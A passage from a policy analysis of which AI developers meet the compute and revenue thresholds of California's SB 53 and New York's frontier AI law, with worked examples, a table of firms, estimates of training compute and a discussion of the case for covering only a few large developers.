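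New York exempts universities in the state only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. If a laboratory at one of these universities trained a frontier model and sold access to it, the exemption would not cover the commercial part. California exempts no universities. The New York act defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation, or a group of these acting in concert. A government laboratory is therefore outside the act, and two companies that train a model jointly may count as one developer. California's act does not define "person".

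Large frontier developers must renew their New York disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. A listed company need only name owners of 50 per cent or more. The penalty clause applies to any person that operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing, but the act never defines that term. The drafters presumably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Otherwise the clause would seem to expose ordinary business customers to penalties, even though they have no duty to file.

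### Four invented developers

The table applies both tests to four developers that do not exist.

| Developer | Training operations | Revenue in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product | 4 × 10^26 | $0 | Frontier developer |
| AI subsidiary of a conglomerate | 3 × 10^25 | $40 billion | Outside both laws |
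| Start-up tuning an open-weight model | 2 × 10^24 of its own, on a base of 3 × 10^26 | $8 million | Outside both laws, or frontier developer, depending on the reading |
| Fast-growing company in 2027 | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Frontier developer until the end of 2027, then large frontier developer |

At the speed assumed earlier, the rich laboratory's training run would take about 116 days on 100,000 chips. The run uses four times the compute threshold, but the laboratory does not have to publish a safety framework while it has no sales. As long as it keeps the model in-house, it does not have to publish a transparency report either. Its only duties are to report incidents and to be honest in anything it says about catastrophic risk. If an investor with a large business elsewhere gained control of the laboratory, the full set of duties would apply immediately.

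Suppose the conglomerate's subsidiary starts reinforcement learning that will add 8 × 10^25 operations to its model, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of that work, though its own sales are only $5 million. An independent laboratory with the same sales and the same model would owe only the light duties.

The group might try to avoid this by dividing the work. One subsidiary could train the base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another could fine-tune it with 2 × 10^25. The affiliate rule pools revenue and does not mention compute, so on the narrow reading of the fine-tuning clause neither subsidiary has used enough compute to meet the threshold. On the broad reading the second one has, because its total includes the base model's compute and comes to 1.1 × 10^26. New York could also treat the two as a group acting in concert. In California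 the group would have a real argument that neither subsidiary meets the threshold, though it might be reluctant to make it in court.

The start-up's fine-tuning costs about $2.8 million at $2 a chip-hour and uses 2 per cent of the threshold compute. Under the narrow reading, the start-up has no obligations. Under the broad one, its total is 3.02 × 10^26 operations, and it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, which a small team could manage. If a retailer with $8 billion in sales did the same work on the same base model, the broad reading would require it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The dispute over fine-tuning therefore matters most to high-revenue companies outside the AI industry.

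The fast-growing company sells $40 million of services in January 2027 and $15 million more in each month than in the one before. Its run rate passes $500 million in February, when monthly sales reach $55 million. Its actual sales for the year pass $500 million during July and total $1.47 billion by the end of December. Its duties in 2027 don't change, because they depend on its 2026 revenue, which was $300 million. If it releases a new frontier model in October 2027, it needs only the basic report. If it releases one in February 2028, it must also provide summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and it must already have a framework in place. A rival that had sold $510 million in 2026 and then stopped growing would have these additional duties a year earlier.

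### What an outsider can check

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a legal rule for one category of product, such as frontier AI, cannot work without some way to determine what belongs to the category. Outsiders have little information about how much compute a developer has used. Neither act requires a developer to publish the number of operations, even in a transparency report. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations in mid-2025.

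An outsider can estimate the computing used from the size of a cluster and the length of a run, but the estimate may not settle whether the developer crossed the threshold. For example, a developer known to have used 50,000 chips for 60 days has used 72 million chip-hours. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is just over the 10^26 threshold. At half that speed, it is about 5 × 10^25, well under the threshold. Only the developer knows the useful speed and how much computing it intended to use when it began. An employee or an investigator could learn the intended amount from a budget or an internal schedule, but a member of the public normally could not.

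Revenue is easier to check when the developer or its parent is a listed company, since it publishes audited accounts. Those accounts may cover a financial year that ends in June or September, in which case an outsider has to calculate calendar-year revenue from quarterly figures. Private companies usually publish no accounts, and the figures reported in the press are often run rates rather than actual revenue for the year. Identifying a private company's affiliates also requires knowing who controls it, which its owners may prefer not to disclose.

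New York's office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The act excludes only contact details from the list, so the office may also be free to publish the owners' names. A company on the list accepts that it meets both tests. A company may be missing because it doesn't meet both tests, has stayed out of New York or hasn't filed. California has no such list, so the main public sign that a company considers itself a large frontier developer there is the framework on its website.

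## Which developers are covered at the end of 2026

On the public evidence, xAI and OpenAI meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, and Anthropic and Google very probably do too. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each earn at least 200 times the revenue threshold and have published safety frameworks, but none of their models has a public compute estimate above 10^26 operations. No start-up or specialist Chinese laboratory appears to meet both thresholds, although some may have trained a model large enough to make them subject to the lighter duties.

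These are judgements, because neither state provides a complete list of covered developers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The state would need the same sources to discover that a developer had crossed the compute threshold and published nothing.

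### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, keeps a public list of models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. A version from about mid-2025 lists 33 models, 25 of them with numerical estimates. Only two estimates exceed 10^26, those for xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26).

The most reliable estimates come from developers that publish a model's size and the amount of data they trained it on. Meta, for example, disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and that it trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the sum is:

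6 × (4.05 × 10^11 weights) × (1.56 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch also estimated the compute for Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. When a developer discloses its hardware, Epoch multiplies the computing power by the training time. It did this for Grok 3 using statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, and rates the result as high-precision. At the useful speed assumed earlier, that many operations would take 100,000 H100-class chips about 133 days. The estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold.

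Sometimes a model's training compute can be estimated only from its training cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch used that to estimate a ninefold range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

For many closed models, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute needed to reach the closed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models get more ability from each operation than older ones, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

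To check the method, Epoch removed each model of known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3 model, about a third below the true figure.

An error of that size can change whether a model near the legal threshold counts as a frontier model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but rates the estimate as low-precision. If the figure is too low by a factor of 2.2, the model used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. Epoch is less sure about Claude Opus 4 and labels that estimate speculative. Epoch extrapolated from the likely compute of an earlier, smaller Claude model to a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2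 × 10^26, which includes the threshold.

Epoch gives no training compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reasoning models use a lot of compute to work through a problem before they answer, so their test scores may relate differently to training compute. Reinforcement learning is also very important to these models, and the laws count the compute used for it towards the total.

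The evidence is thinner for 2026 because most developers of closed models have disclosed nothing about the compute behind that year's releases. In a September 2026 overview, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also estimated that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run in the summer of 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 operations.

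Outsiders can still estimate how much computing capacity a company has, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does so for five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These estimates don't show how much computing went into any one model, since companies also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. But 10^26 operations is now a small amount for these developers. The largest data centre Epoch knows of, which Amazon and Anthropic run in New Carlisle, Indiana, has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100 chips. At the assumed speed, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days.

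Anthropic's spending also suggests that it has trained a model above the threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the $139 million calculated earlier, 10^26 operations cost less than a day and a half of that spending. Anthropic could have kept every model since Claude Opus 4 below the threshold, but only deliberately.

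### The firms

The table shows each firm's position in California at the end of 2026, when the revenue threshold applies to 2025 revenue. "Disclosed" means the company made the fact public, "estimated" means someone worked it out from partial information, and "unknown" covers the rest.

| Firm | Evidence of a model above 10^26 operations | 2025 revenue, including affiliates | Safety framework, and whether it refers to SB 53 | Status |
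|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Estimated: yes | Estimated: about $10 billion or more | Disclosed: yes, written to fit the state laws | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Estimated: Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Disclosed: $4.59 billion | Disclosed: yes, written for SB 53 | Large frontier developer, very probably |
| Google | Unknown, but very likely | Disclosed: over $100 billion | Disclosed: yes; reference to SB 53 unknown | Large frontier developer, very probably |
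| Meta | Estimated: Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25; later models unknown | Disclosed: over $100 billion | Disclosed: yes; reference unknown | Large frontier developer, probably |
| xAI/SpaceX | Estimated: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 | Estimated: over $10 billion | Disclosed: yes; reference unknown | Large frontier developer |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Disclosed: over $100 billion | Disclosed: yes; reference unknown | Depends on compute |
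| Amazon | Unknown | Disclosed: over $100 billion | Disclosed: yes; reference unknown | Depends on compute |
| Nvidia | Estimated: Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8 × 10^25; later models unknown | Disclosed: over $100 billion | Disclosed: yes; reference unknown | Depends on compute |
| Mistral | Estimated: Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25; later models unknown | Estimated: under $500 million | Unknown | Probably outside |
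| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Estimated: little or none | Unknown | Frontier developer at most |
| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Estimated: under $500 million | Unknown | Frontier developer at most |
| Reflection AI | Unknown | Estimated: under $500 million | Unknown | Frontier developer at most |
| DeepSeek | Estimated: below in October 2025; later models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Outside on the 2025 evidence |
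| Moonshot | Unknown | Estimated: under $500 million | Unknown | Frontier developer at most |
| Z.ai | Estimated: GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25; later models unknown | Estimated: under $500 million | Unknown | Probably outside |
| Alibaba | Estimated: Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10^24; later models unknown | Disclosed: over $100 billion | Unknown | Depends on compute |
| Xiaomi | Unknown | Disclosed: tens of billions of dollars | Unknown | Depends on compute |

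GPT-4.5 is not the only evidence for including OpenAI in the table. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put recent models from OpenAI and xAI above the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins expected other major laboratories to cross it soon, but noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it.

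Google has not published a compute figure for any recent Gemini model, but it is fairly safe to infer that it has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, used 5 × 10^25, so Google needed only to double that within three years. Epoch's preliminary estimate put Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at a similar level in mid-2025, while the model was still in training, and Meta is one of the five developers whose capacity Epoch tracks. I am less confident about the other large companies.

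Nvidia's largest estimated model would have needed more than five times the compute to cross the threshold, and Epoch's 2025 list has no model from Microsoft or Amazon. The list is weak evidence that neither company has crossed it, because Epoch reviewed Microsoft's releases exhaustively but not Amazon's, and it set aside another 22 models that may have exceeded even 10^25 operations. Much of Microsoft's AI business runs on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft did not train.

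### Revenue for the calendar year

A developer's run rate can differ greatly from its calendar-year revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, which takes its figures from the company's October 2026 IPO registration statement. But Anthropic's run rate had already reached about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*.

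If SB 53 had taken effect a year earlier, Anthropic would have counted as below the $500 million revenue threshold throughout 2025, unless an affiliate's revenue had put it over. It would have had only the lighter duties when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Under the $100 million threshold in the July 2025 draft, it would have had to publish a safety framework.

Anthropic's own revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, so its coverage no longer depends on whether Amazon or Google, two of its largest shareholders, controls it. If either did, that company's revenue would have put Anthropic over the revenue threshold. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the founders and an independent trust expect to keep control after the share sale, which suggests that neither investor has it.

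OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, but its revenue is clearly above the threshold. Epoch puts its annualised revenue at $5 billion at the start of 2025 and $13 billion in August. If that rate rose steadily between those dates and then stayed flat until December, revenue for the year would be about $10 billion.

When customers buy access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The laws don't specify which figure to use.

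You and Bye also report that every other dedicated model developer, including Mistral, the Chinese laboratories and xAI before SpaceX bought it, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. A company whose monthly sales rise steadily from nearly nothing to a $1 billion run rate books about $500 million during the year, and one whose growth accelerates books less. The table's estimates for the smaller firms rest on this reasoning, which does not prove that each booked less than $500 million in 2025. The estimates would be wrong for a company that already had large, stable sales at the start of the year.

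The revenue test for DeepSeek would also count the fees that its affiliate High-Flyer, a hedge fund manager, earned in 2025, because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls both companies. DeepSeek's own sales are therefore not enough to determine whether it meets the test.

The basis for all these positions changes on 1 January 2027, when 2026 revenue replaces 2025 revenue and New York's duties begin. The large companies' positions will stay the same. Among the rest, a fast-growing developer such as Mistral or Moonshot is the most likely to change position, though besides higher revenue it would need a model above 10^26 operations. Outsiders may not notice when such a company crosses the revenue threshold, because Epoch AI warns that no single figure in its *AI companies* database, compiled mostly from company statements and press reports, is completely reliable.

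### Published frameworks as evidence

A company that publishes a framework because the law requires one has accepted that it is a large frontier developer. But many companies had frameworks before any law required them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、米カリフォルニア州のAI規制法案「SB 53」を支持* (2025), a Japanese report on Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and similar practices at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI had also published frameworks by the time Newsom signed SB 53. These early frameworks were voluntary, so they are not evidence that a company had used 10^26 operations.

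Documents written for the statutes are better evidence of coverage. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. A July 2026 legal briefing on Mondaq describes OpenAI's framework as expressly designed to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. The briefing also calls it voluntary, so it is not a formal admission that OpenAI is covered, but a company that believed it was exempt probably wouldn't write one.

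A developer that has not published a safety framework may still be covered. Alibaba and Xiaomi clearly exceed the revenue threshold but have not published one, either because their models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations or because they do not think an American state law applies to them.

### Three borderline firms

xAI is the clearest case on compute and the most awkward on revenue. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, used Epoch's figures to put its annualised revenue at $500 million in 2025. A growing company that reached that rate during the year would probably have booked less than $500 million, so on its own sales xAI could have owed only the basic report while holding the largest known training run in the world.

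The affiliate rule closes this gap. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026), so SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total from that date at the latest. It probably counted earlier, because Musk controlled both companies. xAI had also gained advertising revenue by merging with X, the social network, in March 2025. If SpaceX had been an outside investor with a minority stake, xAI's status would have depended on a few hundred million dollars of chatbot subscriptions.

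The Chinese group Alibaba earns more than 200 times the revenue threshold from online shopping, cloud computing and other businesses, so the compute test alone decides whether it is a large frontier developer. Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, is the latest Qwen model with a known compute figure on Epoch's list. It used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, about a thirteenth of the 10^26 threshold. If Alibaba's training compute had then grown fivefold a year, the rate Epoch finds for frontier language models, it would have passed the threshold in the spring of 2026.

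No public evidence shows that Alibaba has passed the compute threshold. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips, and Epoch leaves Alibaba out of its company database because so little data is available. If Alibaba has passed the threshold, it is a large frontier developer, because its revenue is already high enough. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is in a similar position. Epoch estimates that its Doubao-pro model was trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold.

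Safe Superintelligence clearly falls below the revenue threshold. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024, and it says it plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. By the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. A training run of 10^26 operations at $2 a chip-hour would cost less than 5 per cent of that, so the company could afford to become a frontier developer, but it has not disclosed whether it has done so.

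Even if it has, it would owe only the light duties, because interest on its cash, about $120 million a year at 4 per cent, would not lift it over the revenue threshold. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Reflection AI, which plans to release open-weight models, could be in the same position.

### Why the published counts disagree

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* contradicts itself on how many companies the law covers. It states that no current foundation model meets the compute threshold, which it describes as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But it also estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If no company had trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, none would be a frontier developer and the law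 would cover none of them.

The first statement is mistaken. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the law, and even GPT-4, from 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold by Epoch's estimate. The claim was reasonable a year or so earlier, in October 2024, when Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model believed to exceed 10^26 operations.

The second statement is much closer, although Brookings reaches it by describing large frontier developers as an additional category defined by revenue. If revenue alone defined the category, the law would cover thousands of ordinary companies. The estimate of five to eight instead fits rich companies that build general-purpose models. In the table, four firms meet both tests with reasonable confidence. Adding Meta makes five, and adding Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia makes eight. Alibaba and Xiaomi would bring the total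 to ten if both have crossed the compute threshold.

Other published counts are of models rather than developers, and they include only models known to outsiders. Singer and Phillips-Robins counted "only a few" in October 2025, and the briefing on Mondaq still counted "only a handful" in July 2026. Several of these models can belong to one company, and the counts may leave out a company that discloses nothing, however large its training runs.

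### Forecasts of how many models will pass the threshold

Epoch AI calculated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the largest models would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. By October 2024, it had widened this forecast to 2024 or 2025. The first model it estimated to be above the threshold was Grok 3, in February 2025, slightly later than Epoch's original forecast.

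Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) went on to forecast how many would follow. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run each year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. They assumed that other models would be spread below the largest in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. Then they projected the total number of notable models a year, drew that many from the distribution and counted those above 10^26. Their projections of the number released by the start of each year were:

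| Scenario | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after clusters now under construction | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The median projection also had ten such models by the start of 2026. Epoch's mid-2025 list had two models with compute estimates above the threshold and eight with no estimate. Even if all eight had passed 10^26, which is unlikely, the total would have been ten. Only a handful were known in July 2026, well short of the path to 30 and closer to the conservative scenario.

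The forecast may still be right, because the shortage of known models could reflect secrecy rather than a real slowdown. The median scenario assumed that the compute of the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Grok 3, that implies a run of about 4.5 × 10^27 operations by August 2026, nine times the largest known one. There is some evidence of a slowdown. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing, strengthened doubts about whether ever-larger initial training runs were worth the cost. But the article argues that the race to scale them up is not over.

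Epoch's forecast also differs from the laws in what it counts. It counts a base model and any versions further trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. A state regulator could treat them as separate models, each needing its own transparency report if it passed the threshold. The forecast also leaves out models that developers never announce, while the laws apply to a developer from the first day of a large enough training run.

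It also does not predict how many companies the laws will bind, which Epoch names as a question for future work. In its median scenario, by 2030 only 11 notable models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest training run, while the cumulative total above 10^26 operations reaches 235. Most of the models above the threshold would then be well behind the frontier. If smaller companies train many of them, revenue will decide who has to publish a framework far more often than it does at the end of 2026, when nearly every developer known to have passed 10^26 operations is also rich.

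## The case for covering only a few large developers

At the end of 2026, California's two thresholds apply to somewhere between four and ten companies, nearly all of them rich. The law's supporters wanted roughly this result, but they disagree about which threshold best produces it.

The advocacy groups Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In an August 2025 letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, they wrote that developers above 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on training, and that the bill would put "no burden on smaller companies" (Encode AI, 2025). They saw a very large training run as itself a sign of wealth. They mentioned only the compute test, although Wiener had agreed to add a revenue test three weeks earlier.

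### The newest risks and the costliest models

The sponsors expect new dangers to appear first in the models that cost the most to train. In a September letter to Governor Newsom, Encode AI (2025) and 22 other groups wrote that "the largest AI developers with the most advanced systems may pose the highest risks". *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, states that training compute correlates strongly with ability among models of a given type. If so, the developer with the largest training run will usually be the first to build a model that can, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen. Other developers will get there later, as methods improve and computing becomes cheaper. A state can therefore get early warning by watching a few companies, and use what it learns to prepare for the rest.

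Senator Scott Wiener's office supported this with a finding by Newsom's expert group. The group found that between March and June 2025, evidence had grown that models could help novices with weapons of mass destruction and that developers could lose control of their models. Some of that evidence came from the leading companies, and California Assembly staff quoted two examples from the group's report. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

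These reports show that leading developers were finding such abilities, but not that other developers' models lacked them, since a small developer that runs no such tests has nothing to report. The examples also cannot justify the 10^26 threshold in particular, because Epoch AI has no compute estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro or for o3, one of the two models in OpenAI's report.

The signatories of the September letter, many of whom work on harm to children, also compared AI with social media. They argued that large companies had released social media to a generation of young people before lawmakers understood the danger. Some of the same companies now build their most advanced models into services with many millions of users. This is a good reason to watch large companies, but it is only loosely related to SB 53, whose safety frameworks deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage from a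 single incident, not with gradual harm to young users.

The sponsors also presented the bill as protection for companies that already take precautions. In its press release on the July 2025 amendments, Encode AI said the bill would write into law the voluntary commitments of developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic "to level the playing field". Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and staff, and a developer that skips the tests can release its model sooner. If its rivals are close behind, they will be tempted to do the same. A legal duty on all of them removes the advantage of skipping the tests.

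Under this argument, the law can exempt developers that are too far behind to put competitive pressure on the leaders, but it must cover every close rival, including foreign ones. Neither Alibaba nor Xiaomi has published a safety framework.

### Who can afford the duties

A small company cannot spread the cost of compliance over many sales. Suppose that writing a framework, running the tests and reporting to the state cost $5 million a year. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and half of revenue for one with $10 million. The smaller company might hire fewer engineers or decide not to build a large model, which would leave the established developers with less competition. Discouraging small developers would also work against SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster, which is meant to widen access to computing power.

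In their August letter, the sponsors also called the duties minimal compared with what the large companies were already doing voluntarily. A small developer could also bear duties that light, unless they are light only because the large companies have already paid for safety teams and tests that a start-up would have to build from nothing. The sponsors gave no figures in the letter for what compliance would cost a developer of any size.

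### Knowing in advance

A company can usually work out whether it meets both tests before its duties begin. Its revenue appears in its accounts, and it is unlikely to cross the compute threshold by accident, because a single training run of 10^26 operations takes tens of millions of chip-hours that it must plan and pay for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a similar advantage for regulators. Large runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies are attempting them, and they can roughly predict the results from the usual relation between compute and ability. The paper ties these benefits to the years when developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the initial training run.

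A law could instead cover any model with dangerous abilities. A developer could not know whether such a law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and experts might still disagree about the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law would also discourage developers from investigating their models, since a company that never looked for dangerous abilities would find none and have no obligations under it.

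The compute and revenue tests give less certain results near the thresholds, as the dispute over fine-tuning shows. The law firm Orrick also warns in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that a developer outside the law today could later fall under it, because advances in computing and continued investment could bring more models over the threshold. Neither doubt affects the largest developers, since a company with $5 billion in sales that plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations falls under the law on any reading.

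### Who backed the final thresholds

Wiener told the Assembly in July 2025 that the bill focused only on "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development". Under the July text, the Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer, but could not extend it to poorer developers or those behind the frontier. If such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this to the legislature and propose a way to manage it.

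The September text extended the law slightly beyond large developers by adding the lighter tier, which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as a baseline for all frontier developers. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million did little to narrow the law in the short term. At the lower threshold, *SB 53 FAQs* had counted only two developers known to meet both tests. The increase mattered more for companies that were still growing.

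Governor Hochul backed the same thresholds to align New York with California. Alignment is a reason to copy California's figures, whatever they were, but it doesn't support $500 million in particular as the revenue threshold.

Anthropic supported the September text and told the legislature that smaller companies were "less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Only the point about burdens supports a revenue test. The compute test already excludes companies that do not build very large models, and once a small company has trained one, it no longer matters how likely small companies are to do so. Anthropic also warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

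Anthropic had something to gain from the law. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so complying would be easier for it than for a rival that did neither. But the rules it asked for would also bind it from the start, because its 2025 revenue was far above the threshold.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also supported California's law. Its paper *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers disclosure and incident reports to technical mandates or government approval before release. It argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so legislators should first collect the information they need to write better rules. It also warns that a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could become a poor measure of the abilities it was meant to capture, and that quarterly risk summaries could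 become a formality if companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

### Revenue in place of compute

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, also wants the law to spare small companies, but it thinks compute and training cost are poor ways to identify them. In May 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test, Appenzeller and Perault argued on the firm's website for using revenue instead (*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*).

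Supporters of covering only large developers contrast AI models with large buildings. An expensive building almost certainly has a large developer, and its cost is fairly easy to measure. Neither is true of AI. A small team may spend $100 million of its investors' money on a model because it could not otherwise compete with the large companies. Treating it as a large company because of that spending would put it further behind.

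A model's cost can also be hard to determine. One company may pay for the initial training, another for fine-tuning on examples written by people, and a third for reinforcement learning. If one company spends $10 million tuning a model that another trained for $40 million, the result could count as a $10 million model or a $50 million one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made one model by training one of Meta's Llama models on reasoning examples. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, but that all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion.

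This objection is strong against a cost test that does not specify which costs count, but weaker against New York's original bill, which counted only the final training run. Under that count, the DeepSeek model would have fallen far below the bill's $5 million minimum for distilled models. But Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90 per cent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run.

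They object to compute thresholds because computers get faster, so a laptop may one day do work that now takes a large data centre. They cite as a warning a 2023 proposal by the campaign group Pause AI to require government approval for any model with more than one billion parameters. Two years later, most commercial models were larger than that. That proposal was based on model size rather than training compute, however, and a threshold of 10^26 operations leaves much more room for computers to improve, since a single H100-class chip would need thousands of years to perform that many.

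They argue that a company earns revenue only after it has released a product and found customers, and that it can use this revenue to pay for lawyers and auditors. They say a revenue test regulates how companies use AI rather than how they develop it. That description does not fit a test that counts the sales of a whole corporate group, because an affiliate's supermarket sales are not evidence of how anyone uses the group's AI models. Those sales do suggest that the group can afford a compliance team.

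The level of the threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. Appenzeller and Perault consider a $5 million threshold proposed in Colorado far too low. They suggest borrowing from congressional bills on market power, one of which had a $550 billion cutoff. They also think a $100 billion revenue threshold proposed in Texas would probably still separate small companies from large ones. The Texas threshold is 200 times California's and, judging by 2025 revenue, would exempt OpenAI and Anthropic.

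Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the outcome because it invests in start-ups, and a high revenue threshold would put the duties on their largest rivals. The firm discloses on its website that some of the information it publishes comes from companies in its portfolio, and the cost estimates are its own. These are reasons for more caution about the suggested thresholds, since a figure as high as $100 billion would exempt some of the best-funded AI developers in the world. They do not weaken the point that a model's cost is hard to divide among several companies, which anyone can check.

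### Regulating the company rather than the model

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to cover only a few companies, but would identify them by their spending on research. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It counts only research aimed at models trained on extensive, diverse data that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical person. They offer the figure and the wording as illustrations, and say lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute or combine several conditions.

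One of their reasons is that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability, partly because newer models also gain ability from the computing they use while answering. But they would object to any test based on a model's properties, because some dangers do not come from a single model. A hostile government might steal a secret training method that a company failed to protect and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. A company might also own one model that can carry out complex tasks on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone.

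Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because their systems change constantly and need continuous monitoring. American regulators approve drugs one product at a time, because a drug develops slowly and seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

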